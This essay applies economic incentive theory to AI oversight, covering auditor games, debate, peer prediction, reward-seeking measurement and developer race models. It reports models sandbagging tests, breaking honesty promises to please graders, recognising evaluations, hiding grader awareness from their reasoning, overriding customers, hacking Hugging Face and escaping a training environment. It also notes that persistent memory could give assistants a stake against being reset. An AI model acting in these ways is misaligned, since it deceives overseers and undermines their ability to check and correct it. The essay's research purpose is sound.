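All these mechanisms require the designer to keep her promises. When the two buyers share a limit of $71, neither loses anything by revealing its ability. But once the stronger buyer has revealed its ability, the human would like to cut that buyer's limit to $60. If the buyer expects this, it will deliberately do badly on the test. Bostrom's token scheme had the same weakness.

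The mechanisms also rely on free, unlimited rewards. An employer has to pay for bonuses, but a reward in training is only a number, so Bergemann and colleagues let the designer make it as large as she likes. They model a forbidden action as having a reward of minus infinity, which assumes that somebody can prevent the action.

A large numerical reward influences a system only if the system acts as if it wants the reward. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that an AI's preferences could be whatever training has reinforced, a compact description of consistent choices, or an ideal that competition will push systems towards, much as Omohundro argued. The theorems apply only to a system that weighs rewards against its other aims in a stable way. The analysis also covers only a single round of reporting and acting, whereas a real developer can revise the rules after seeing what a system does.

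### When the checker needs a reason to check

A monitor may have little reason to do its job. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 theory of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment. In the paper's model, an AI solver produces answers and an AI auditor decides which ones to check, and both respond to rewards.

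Suppose the solver gains 2 from a persuasive but wrong answer and loses 10 if the auditor catches it. The auditor earns 10 for catching a bad answer. Each check costs it 1, and it loses another 2 if the answer turns out to be good. If the auditor checked more than 20% of answers, the solver would always answer properly. The auditor would then have nothing to catch and would stop checking, and the solver would go back to bad answers. The only equilibrium is a mixture, in which

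$$\text{share of good answers}=\frac{r_{\text{catch}}-r_{\text{audit}}}{r_{\text{catch}}+r_{\text{fp}}}=\frac{10-1}{10+2}=75\%,$$

$$\text{share checked}=\frac{\Omega}{r_A-r_M}=\frac{2}{10}=20\%.$$

Here $r_{\text{catch}}$ is the auditor's reward for catching a bad answer, $r_{\text{audit}}$ is its loss from checking, and $r_{\text{fp}}$ is its loss from a false alarm. $\Omega$ is the solver's gain from a bad answer, and $r_A-r_M$ is the solver's penalty for getting caught.

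If the designer doubles the penalty to 20, the auditor checks only 10% of answers, and the share of good answers stays at 75%. The heavier penalty deters the solver only until the auditor starts checking less often. To improve the answers, the designer has to change the auditor's rewards. Doubling the reward for catching a bad answer raises the share of good answers to about 86%.

The problem disappears if the designer can commit to a rate of checking. If she committed to checking slightly more than 20% of answers, the solver would always answer properly, and a heavier penalty would let her check fewer. But she would need an auditor that keeps checking even though it never finds anything.

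Agarwal and colleagues propose changing the rewards throughout training instead. They point out that the equilibrium is generally unstable and that training changes systems gradually, so well-timed adjustments might keep the pair near good behaviour with little checking. They tried this with two small language models. One wrote programs or declined to answer, and the other wrote tests to catch errors. An algorithm chose among eight sets of rewards during training. The share of problems answered wrongly fell from 62% to 29%, but stayed at about 60% under fixed rewards.

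Each method had only one training run. On a separate benchmark, the system trained with changing rewards gave wrong answers to 57% of problems, compared with 84% for a system trained on a simple fixed reward. It also declined to answer much more often and solved fewer problems overall.

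## Do AI systems respond to incentives as the theory assumes?

Agarwal and colleagues' solver and auditor adapted to new rewards only because a training algorithm kept modifying both systems, whereas an employee who hears about a bonus can change her plans the same afternoon. Mechanism design assumes agents like the employee, who understand the rules and want what the rules offer, so its usefulness for AI depends on whether training produces similar agents.

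### Reward as payment and as reinforcement

A worker works because she expects a wage and wants it, whereas a training reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action, even if nothing in the system represents reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner used this difference to argue that reward probably won't be the main thing that systems trained this way pursue. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, repeats Turner's example of an AI that learns to pick up trash. It ends up with a routine of grabbing trash that appears near the centre of its view, and nothing in that routine refers to reward. If the AI came across the computer that stores its score, it would have no reason to tamper with it unless training had already reinforced tampering.

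If Turner is right, some standard results in economics don't carry over. In the hidden-action model, the agent recalculates as soon as the principal raises a bonus, but Turner's AI would go on as before until further training changed its routines. Even during training, the size of a reward may not matter much, because some common algorithms rescale the rewards within each group of attempts, so doubling all of them changes nothing. Bergemann and colleagues' designer can make rewards as large as she likes, but with such an algorithm, making them larger would have no effect.

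Turner's argument shows that a system doesn't have to pursue reward, but it might still learn to. A system that works out what its grader checks may score better than one that doesn't, and training would then reinforce that kind of thinking along with everything else that led to the high score.

### How training could select for reward-seeking

Evolutionary biologists have a formula for how selection changes a trait, the Price equation. In its simplest form, the average level $\bar z$ of a trait changes by

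$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w},$$

where $w$ is fitness, or reward in the case of training. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 20% of its answers. Those answers earn 0.8 on average and the others earn 0.5, so the overall average is 0.56. If training makes each answer more common in proportion to its reward, the share that involves thinking about the grader rises to 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.56, or about 29%. Nobody rewarded the thinking itself.

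*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a small simulation in which reward depends only on the quality of an action. A separate trait still spread when it was positively correlated with quality, and declined when the correlation was negative. A trait that no action displayed couldn't spread, however useful it might have been. Likewise, training can favour thinking about graders only if the model already does it occasionally.

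A general habit also has an advantage when training is varied. If 10,000 practice attempts all take place in one environment, a routine suited to that environment gets 10,000 chances to improve. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, each local routine gets 100 chances, while the habit of working out what the grader rewards can still get practice in all 10,000. *Physics of RL*, a post, shows in a toy mathematical model that the more varied the environments are, the rarer reward-seeking can be at the start and still take over. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It also predicts that, for the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments,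 such as seeking reward.

In the toy model, the prediction holds only if reward-seeking gives the system an advantage on average and transfers between environments at least as well as local skills do. The model also treats each answer as either reward-seeking or not, and assumes that improving at a task in one of these ways doesn't help with the other. A commenter pointed out that arithmetic also generalises well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. So varied training should favour general strategies, but experiments are needed to find out whether it favours thinking about the grader.

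### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model behaves the same way as an aligned one as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers distinguished the two by changing what a model believed about its grader.

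The researchers wrote descriptions of fictional worlds in which, for example, OpenAI's automated grader favours one style of Python code. A language model expanded each description into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, and the researchers trained the model under study on them. The documents described what the grader favoured but not how AI systems responded, so the model couldn't simply copy their behaviour. The researchers used documents rather than a prompt because a model might have treated a preference stated in a prompt as false or as a test.

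An early version of the method failed. It taught a model one authority's preference at a time, and the researchers tried it on models they had trained to please a known authority. One of these aimed to please OpenAI's leadership. When the documents told it that European law required a certain coding style, it reasoned that the leadership would endorse the law, and it adopted the style. Højmark and colleagues then gave each model two opposed preferences, and trained a second copy on the reverse. If $R(G_f,D_{\neg f})$ is how often the model does $f$ when the grader wants it and the developers don't, the measure is

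$$R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f).$$

A positive gap means the model follows the grader. This version identified the correct authority for every test model on short programming tasks.

They applied it to checkpoints (saved copies) from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability without any safety training. In one task, the model can finish its work only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

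| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

If the late checkpoint had been following the company's leadership, the difference would have been in the opposite direction. Before it saw any of the documents, it broke the promise about as often as in the 87% condition, which suggests it was already acting as if graders reward finished work. The documents also contain a lot about honesty, which Højmark and colleagues suspect made the models more honest overall, since the early checkpoint broke the promise much less often after training on either set of documents than before.

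Later checkpoints also favoured the grader's preference more on coding style choices where neither option was better. This trend appeared across 14 sets of tasks, though it was stronger in some than in others. When the documents instead described conflicts between users, the leadership and European law, the results changed comparatively little over the training run. The researchers also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

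These results come from unreleased checkpoints on coding tasks. For a course project, vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, which has public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The project found no such effect. One small replication can't overturn the o3 results, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a reward-seeker.

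### The trouble with an agent that wants its reward

Alexander Meinke, who worked on both Apollo papers, thinks the question is largely settled for current systems. He writes in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking, which he distinguishes from reward hacking. OpenAI's boat hacked its reward by circling for points, but it had no concept of a reward. A model that considers rigging a program's tests, then decides against it because a grader would notice, is reward-seeking without hacking anything.

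That second model behaves as Becker's offender does when detection is likely enough. But it responds to its own guess about the grader, so the incentive disappears when it expects no grader, or one it can fool. This limits how far a mechanism can control it through penalties, though an economist might find its response to them reassuring. Meinke cites an incident in which models hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. He argues that training had surely never rewarded that particular act, so the models must have arrived at it by pursuing high scores.

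Reward-seeking also makes the usual remedies less reliable. If developers punish bad behaviour in one setting, the model may learn only what graders want in that setting. A good result on an alignment test may show only that the model recognised the test. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sided with the user over the grader because it took the conflict between them to be a test. Researchers also can't rely on a model to write down its reasoning about graders. Anthropic reported that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

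So the mechanisms in the previous section work only if the agent cares about its reward, but such an agent is dangerous wherever the mechanism has a gap. A developer who could train a system to care about the task itself would have less need for mechanism design.

### Promises made to a finished model

Customers can't retrain a model, so they can offer it only instructions, permissions and promises. In an early experiment, *Of Models and Tin Men* (2023), Steve Phelps and Rebecca Ranson gave agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a simple online shopping task in which the model's own values conflicted with the customer's objectives. Agents built on both models overrode the customer. When the researchers changed who knew what, GPT-3.5 adjusted its behaviour in more varied ways, while GPT-4 kept more rigidly to the values it learned in training. Principal-agent theory assumes that an agent exploits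 whatever the principal can't see, so GPT-4 fit the theory less well than GPT-3.5 did.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) studies personal assistants that keep a memory, an account and a stream of tasks over weeks. Su argues that an incentive must be something the principal can set, must depend on verified results, and must change what the agent can do or what it gets, so a promise in a prompt does not qualify. In 240 runs with two language models on 60 checkable tasks, motivational wording in the prompt had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). A test this small could miss a modest effect. The models also may not have believed the promises, which is why Højmark and colleagues kept theirs out of the prompt.

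Allocating more resources did work. On the hardest tasks, a policy that could assign a stronger model or more computing effort raised the success rate from 60% to 100%, but it cost 4.8 times as much, so success per dollar fell by about two thirds. Success per dollar would have risen only if the original success rate had been below 1/4.8, or about 21%.

Su measures responsiveness as an elasticity, the percentage change in the principal's return on investment divided by the percentage change in some lever $\ell$:

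$$\varepsilon_\ell=\frac{\Delta \text{ROI}/\text{ROI}}{\Delta \ell/\ell}.$$

The levers include the size of the model and the time it spends thinking. A larger model does better work whether or not it has preferences, so a system with none could have a high elasticity. The measure can't distinguish an agent that tries harder from one that has better resources. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to promise the system a larger model for future tasks and check whether its work on the current task changes.

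Su's simulation does include promises of that kind. The return on resources rose from 7.09 to 16.67, and the share of claimed successes that were false fell from 33% to 12%. But the simulated agent responds to incentives because Su programmed it to, so these figures can't show that a language model would.

Under the theory behind the simulation, an agent that could lose future bonuses will work for a smaller bonus. In the hidden-action example, an agent offered a bonus of 20 idles, because it expects 8 from idling and only 6 from working. Suppose a single failure ends all bonuses for good. Su's formula implies that the agent will work if it values the next period at least 25% as much as this one, since (8 − 6)/8 = 0.25. That assumes idling always leads to failure and work never does. In the example, the chance of success is actually 0.8 for working and 0.4 for idling. An agent that always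 works then expects a total of $V=6+0.8\delta V$, where $\delta$ is the weight it gives to the next period, and idling once reduces what it expects from later periods by $0.4\delta V$. This loss offsets the gain of 2 only if $\delta$ is at least 0.5, twice Su's figure.

Su suggests raising $\delta$ by letting an assistant keep its memory, identity and record. If that worked, it would also give the assistant a reason to avoid being reset or replaced, much as Omohundro predicted for a chess robot. Su recognises that a designer has to keep such incentives in check.

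### Debate

Debate, the best-known mechanism from AI safety research, applies incentives during training. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue about a question in front of a human judge. The systems take turns making short statements, the judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. The proposal rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

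A long sum shows how a judge could settle a question too large to check in full. Alice says that about a million numbers add up to a certain total, and Bob disagrees. Alice must split the list in half and give a subtotal for each half. If her total is wrong, either the subtotals don't add up to it or at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong subtotal, and Alice must split that half in the same way. After 20 rounds, a single number is left, and the judge looks it up. If Alice's original total is right, she can give correct subtotals every time, and Bob never finds an error. Honesty is therefore each debater's best strategy, even though the judge checks only one of the numbers.

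Irving, Christiano and Amodei put this in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited time who hears one argument can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check once found. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger. PSPACE covers problems a computer could solve with limited memory but possibly a very long time. The researchers also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. An image classifier that saw only six pixels was right 59.4% of the time, which rose to 88.9% when two debaters chose which pixels to reveal.

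Bob wins the argument about the sum because he can do the adding himself and see which half is wrong. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described the problem of obfuscated arguments, which arises when he can't. Suppose Alice presents an argument with 100 steps, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob may know that the conclusion is wrong, but if he has to point to the false step, he has a 1% chance of picking it. A dishonest debater can easily produce such an argument, and the honest one may need more computation than is feasible to refute it.

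Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras answered with a new set of rules in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into steps, and the other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each step is to be true. The prover may then challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that step. Bob can now rate each of Alice's 100 steps at 99%. If the judge treats the steps as independent, the whole argument has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, chance of holding, so the judge has good reason to reject it. Alice can't gain by challenging, because she doesn't know where the flaw is and 99% is a fair estimate for any step she picks.

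A dishonest estimator could do the same to a good argument. If Alice's 100 steps were all sound, Bob could still rate each at 99%, and she would gain little by showing that one estimate was off by one percentage point. The proof therefore requires the honest side to have a stable argument, one whose conclusion survives small errors in the estimates. A claim with several independent lines of support might be stable. A long mathematical proof might not be, because it fails if any step fails. Nobody knows how many of the questions that matter for oversight have stable arguments.

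### Do judges pick the honest debater?

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had language models argue for rival answers to questions about a story the judge hadn't read. Model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without the debate. Judges were also more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, as the theory predicts.

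The low baseline makes debate look good, since a judge who hasn't read the story can do little better than guess between two answers. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues tested more kinds of question and more baselines. Debate beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. When the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, debate also beat letting the judge answer alone. On other tasks, such as mathematics and logic, where the judge had the same information but less ability, the comparison with the judge alone was mixed. Scalable oversight is meant to help judges who are less able than the models they oversee, so the mixed result is more important.

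In both experiments, the debaters argued because their prompts told them to. The results therefore help show whether judges recognise the truth, but leave open whether honesty wins when debaters are trained on the judge's verdict. Arnesen, Rein and Michael came closer to testing this in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Training models to win debates made their judges more accurate, but training a lone consultant to persuade did not. Having an opponent seems to have made the difference.

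It is less clear how well this holds when the debaters are far more capable than the judge. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues measured how often a weaker overseer succeeded in four games. They estimated that against a system 400 Elo points stronger, the overseer succeeded 52% of the time in debate and between 9% and 14% of the time in the other three games. A chess player facing a gap that size would expect to score about 9% of the available points. Even the success rate in debate is too low for overseeing a system that could do serious harm.

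### Peer prediction

Unlike debate, peer prediction doesn't need a judge who can follow the argument. It rewards a report for how well it helps to predict somebody else's. Qiu, Carroll and Allen tested it in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026). They scored a model's answer by how much it helped to predict other models' answers to the same question, without using the correct answer. Training on these scores restored most of the truthfulness that a model with 8 billion parameters had lost through malicious training, although the model that computed the scores had only 135 million. When small models judged answers directly, deceptive models 5 to 20 times larger reduced their accuracy to below chance. Peer prediction worked better as the gap in size grew.

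A score based on agreement has the same weakness as Bergemann and colleagues' case of two reviewers, because honesty is only one of several equilibria. Models trained on much the same text also make many of the same mistakes. These shared mistakes are easy to predict, and the score doesn't distinguish them from shared truths.

### Which assumptions hold for current models

The evidence best supports the assumption that incentives work through training. Rewards reliably change what a system does, and competition between debaters can push that change toward honesty. Much less evidence supports treating a finished model as an employee who weighs an offer. Su found that promises in a prompt had no effect, and GPT-4 kept to its trained values when the economists' agent would have adapted.

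Some models now act on what they think a grader wants, which is close to how the theory describes an agent. But contract theorists also assume that the agent knows the rules and has the same preferences across tasks. Højmark and colleagues reversed a model's behaviour by giving it false documents about the rules. They also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular setting, which may be strong in coding and weak in conversation. A developer who wants to rely on an incentive would therefore have to measure the model's response in the setting where it will be used, and again after each round of training.

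## Does competition between AI developers produce too little safety?

Checking how a model responds to incentives after every round of training takes time and money, and a developer that does it may fall behind one that doesn't. Many AI safety researchers therefore expect developers to spend too little on safety. Economic theory gives two reasons for this worry. A developer bears only part of the harm its systems could do, and a developer racing against others may lose the lead if it takes care.

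### Harm to other people

Suppose a new system has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. Spending $x$ billion dollars on safety cuts that chance to $1\%\times e^{-x}$, so each extra billion removes about 63% of the remaining risk. The disaster would cost society 10,000 billion dollars. The developer would lose 100 billion of that, which is everything it is worth. Society wants the lowest total of expected losses and safety spending,

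$$0.01e^{-x}\times 10{,}000+x=100e^{-x}+x,$$

which it reaches at $x=\ln 100$, or about 4.6. The developer counts only its own losses,

$$0.01e^{-x}\times 100+x=e^{-x}+x,$$

and this total is lowest at $x=0$. The first billion would save society about 63 billion in expected losses but would save the developer only 0.63 billion, so the developer gains nothing by spending it. The harm to everyone else is an externality.

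The figures are only illustrative, and economists disagree about how much society should pay to avoid a catastrophe. But the developer in the example has no competitors and would still spend nothing on safety.

Safety research is also partly a public good. Suppose a method for detecting deception in AI models would cost $3 billion to develop and save each of ten developers $1 billion in expected losses. Together they would save $10 billion, but none would pay for it alone. Other safety work, such as testing a company's own model or guarding its computers, mostly benefits the company that does it. Some of it also improves the product, since customers want a chatbot that follows instructions. A company has a reason to pay for such work but also to keep the results secret, which leaves its rivals' systems less safe than they could be.

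Other industries have externalities too, but most products are fairly safe. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) credits customers, courts and regulators for this, and explains why all three may have less influence over AI. Customers can't inspect a neural network, and its developer may not understand it much better. Many of the people harmed never bought the product. A biased program for predicting reoffending, for example, harms defendants, not the court that bought it. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, can't be traced to one company, and a large enough disaster would bankrupt both the company and its insurer. Regulators need technical knowledge that they may lack, and companies can move to another country.

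### The 2013 race model

Racing adds a problem that would exist even if developers suffered the full harm of any disaster they caused. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models $n$ teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c-s$ wins. Its AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

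A team receives 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and $1-e$ if a rival builds a working AI, where $e$ measures the teams' enmity. At $e=0$ they don't care who wins, and at $e=1$ a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. $\mu$ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If $\mu$ is small, even an unskilled team can win by being careless.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows any capabilities, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. All teams then choose the same $s$ and are equally likely to win. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning in place of a rival is worth $se$ to it. On the other hand, it had a $1/n$ chance of winning anyway, and in that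 case its AI is now less likely to work. The gain and the loss balance when

$$\frac{se}{\mu}=\frac1n,\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{\mu}{en},$$

or $s=1$ if this comes to more than 1. With $\mu=2$ and $e=1$, two teams choose complete safety, but five teams choose only 0.4. Each of the five probably won't win, so it has less to lose by being careless.

Now suppose each team knows its own capability $x$ but not its rivals'. It chooses

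$$s(x)=\frac{x}{en-e+1},$$

again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the most risk, because they expect to lose if they are careful.

If every team knows every team's capability, only the gap $\Delta$ between the top two matters, and the leader chooses $s=\Delta/e$. Suppose the gap is 0.3 and $e=1$. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could overtake it with a level just under 0.2, and would prefer a nearly 20% chance of success to seeing its rival win. To stay ahead, the leader must choose 0.3, where the second team could overtake it only by giving up safety completely, so the leader wins with a 70% chance of disaster.

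The paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster for $\mu=2$ and $e=1$:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More rivals and more information both raise the risk here, but the model has exceptions. If $\mu=1$ and $e=0.5$, the risk with five teams is 67% when all capabilities are public, compared with 72% when each team knows only its own. More teams can also lower the risk if capabilities are private and skill matters a lot. With $\mu=5$ and $e=0.5$, going from two teams to five lowers it from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak. Less enmity always lowers the risk, so Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

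If all the teams in the race model merged into one, it would choose complete safety because it would have nobody to beat. The developer in the earlier example also had no rivals, but it spent nothing on safety. This is because a team in the race model suffers the full disaster and safety only slows it down, whereas the developer had to pay to protect other people. A policy that reduces competition would therefore stop the race but leave the externality in place.

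The race model also assumes that one race decides everything and that every team knows how dangerous its own AI is. A team that underestimated the danger would take even more risk. The model leaves out customers, courts and regulators, so it can't show whether they would offset the pressure to cut corners.

### Two kinds of game

Whether developers can agree to be careful depends on what each would gain by breaking the agreement. Suppose two developers each decide whether to be careful or to rush, with these payoffs for A and B:

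| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer gets more by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush and get 1, although each would get 3 if both were careful. Talking won't help, because a developer that expects its rival to be careful gains even more by rushing.

Now suppose customers would avoid a developer that rushed while its rival was careful, so that the payoff from rushing alone falls from 4 to 2. This is an assurance game, in which each developer wants to be careful if the other will be. If A thinks B will be careful with probability $p$, being careful is worth $3p$ to A and rushing is worth $2p+(1-p)$, so A is careful if $p$ is at least one half. Both being careful and both rushing are equilibria, and a developer may rush just because it doesn't trust its rival to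 be careful.

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to a number in this game:

- **High trust:** each developer thinks the other will probably be careful ($p$).
- **Shared upside:** both gain a lot if both are careful (the 3).
- **Low exposure:** a developer that is careful alone doesn't lose much (the 0).
- **Low advantage:** a developer that rushes alone doesn't gain much (the 4, or the 2).
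- **Shared downside:** both do badly if both rush (the 1).

If the payoff from being careful alone rose from 0 to just 0.5, A would need to see only a one-third chance of B being careful to choose care itself. Governments could raise that payoff by, for instance, buying from careful developers. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield suggest that developers correct false beliefs about AI development, share some research problems, open more of their work to oversight and reward companies that follow safety standards.

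They use "cooperation" to mean maintaining some acceptable level of safety, and companies that do this can still compete on everything else. They also point out that the public often benefits when companies fail to cooperate. A price war, for example, is bad for every seller but good for buyers, which is one reason antitrust law forbids companies to fix prices.

### When competition rewards care

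Drug companies also race to be first, yet they test their drugs. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers have made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. They also doubt that being first is always an advantage. A latecomer can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and if that is worth more than a head start, developers have little reason to rush.

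It is easy to add customers to the 2013 model. Suppose they like safe systems enough to make up for a fraction $k$ of the speed that safety costs, so that a team's score is $c-(1-k)s$. If no team knows any capabilities, each now chooses

$$s=\frac{\mu}{en(1-k)}.$$

With five teams, $\mu=2$ and $e=1$, safety rises from 0.4 to 0.8 if $k$ is 0.5, and to the maximum if $k$ is 0.6. If $k$ is above 1, a team improves its chance of winning by being safer, so competition increases safety.

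The length of the race also matters. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models an AI race in which careless developers move faster but risk setbacks and punishment. When the race can be won quickly, careless developers win at society's expense. In longer races, under some conditions, society would do better if developers took more risks, so forcing everyone to be careful would do harm.

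Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that something like the customer effect already exists, and he calls it a race to the top. When recruits join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He also admits that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

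This is a chief executive's account of his own company, and he gives no data. The account is plausible for practices that outsiders can see and care about, but customers in the modified model reward only safety they notice. A business will pay for a chatbot that doesn't leak its files, but it has much less reason to pay for one that is slightly less likely to help a stranger attack a power grid.

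### What developers did in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework under which it might "adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. A player in an assurance game would adopt a rule like this because it wants to be careful only if others are. The drawback is that the least careful developer can then lower everyone's standards.

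GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this pledge with more flexible responses, Semafor reported. According to PC Gamer, Anthropic argued in the new policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". PC Gamer also quoted Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

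The race model predicts these changes, but they are weaker evidence for it than they seem, because a company that wants to drop an expensive promise for any reason has an incentive to blame its rivals. It is also hard to tell whether the developers were in a prisoner's dilemma, where they would have broken their promises whatever they expected of others, or an assurance game, where they would have done so only because they had stopped trusting others to keep theirs.

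Later events fit the prisoner's dilemma less well. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a restricted training environment. The company said it did so "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). That same month, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuous access to its work, whatever its rivals did. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had given up a unilateral commitment to pause. The two decisions are consistent if the evaluators slow Anthropic much less than a pause would, which is the condition that Askell and her co-authors call low exposure.

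Amodei also wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He wanted democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He warned that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. An agreement among rivals to slow down can look like the collusion that antitrust law prohibits.

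The political communication scholar Dave Karpf accepts that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing it down. Even developers who all wanted a slower race could disagree about how to slow it, because a fixed ceiling on capability lets the others catch up with the leader, while a common limit on speed preserves the leader's advantage.

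At the end of September, six AI companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Such an accord can help by raising trust if developers are in an assurance game, where each prefers to invest in safety as long as the others do. It doesn't help if they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each gains by cutting safety whatever the others do.

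### A shared limit on capability

Two months later, OpenAI proposed a limit that companies could measure. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower perplexity. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

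On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, supported the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They would loosen the limits as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. They still want companies to compete, because they think competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent concentrated power. Constantin points out that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it or what would happen to one that didn't. If developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, the limits would fail without checks and penalties, because each company would gain by breaking them.

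Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity is easy to game and leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Developers measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so it doesn't reflect what the model gains from later reinforcement learning. Kaplan expects a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

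Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure equivalent to perplexity, but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that among open-weight models, which anyone can download, capability at the same perplexity rose about half as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier. If that carried over to the leading companies, which Ivanov calls far from given, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. The effect might be smaller, since companies would put more effort into whatever the cap didn't cover.

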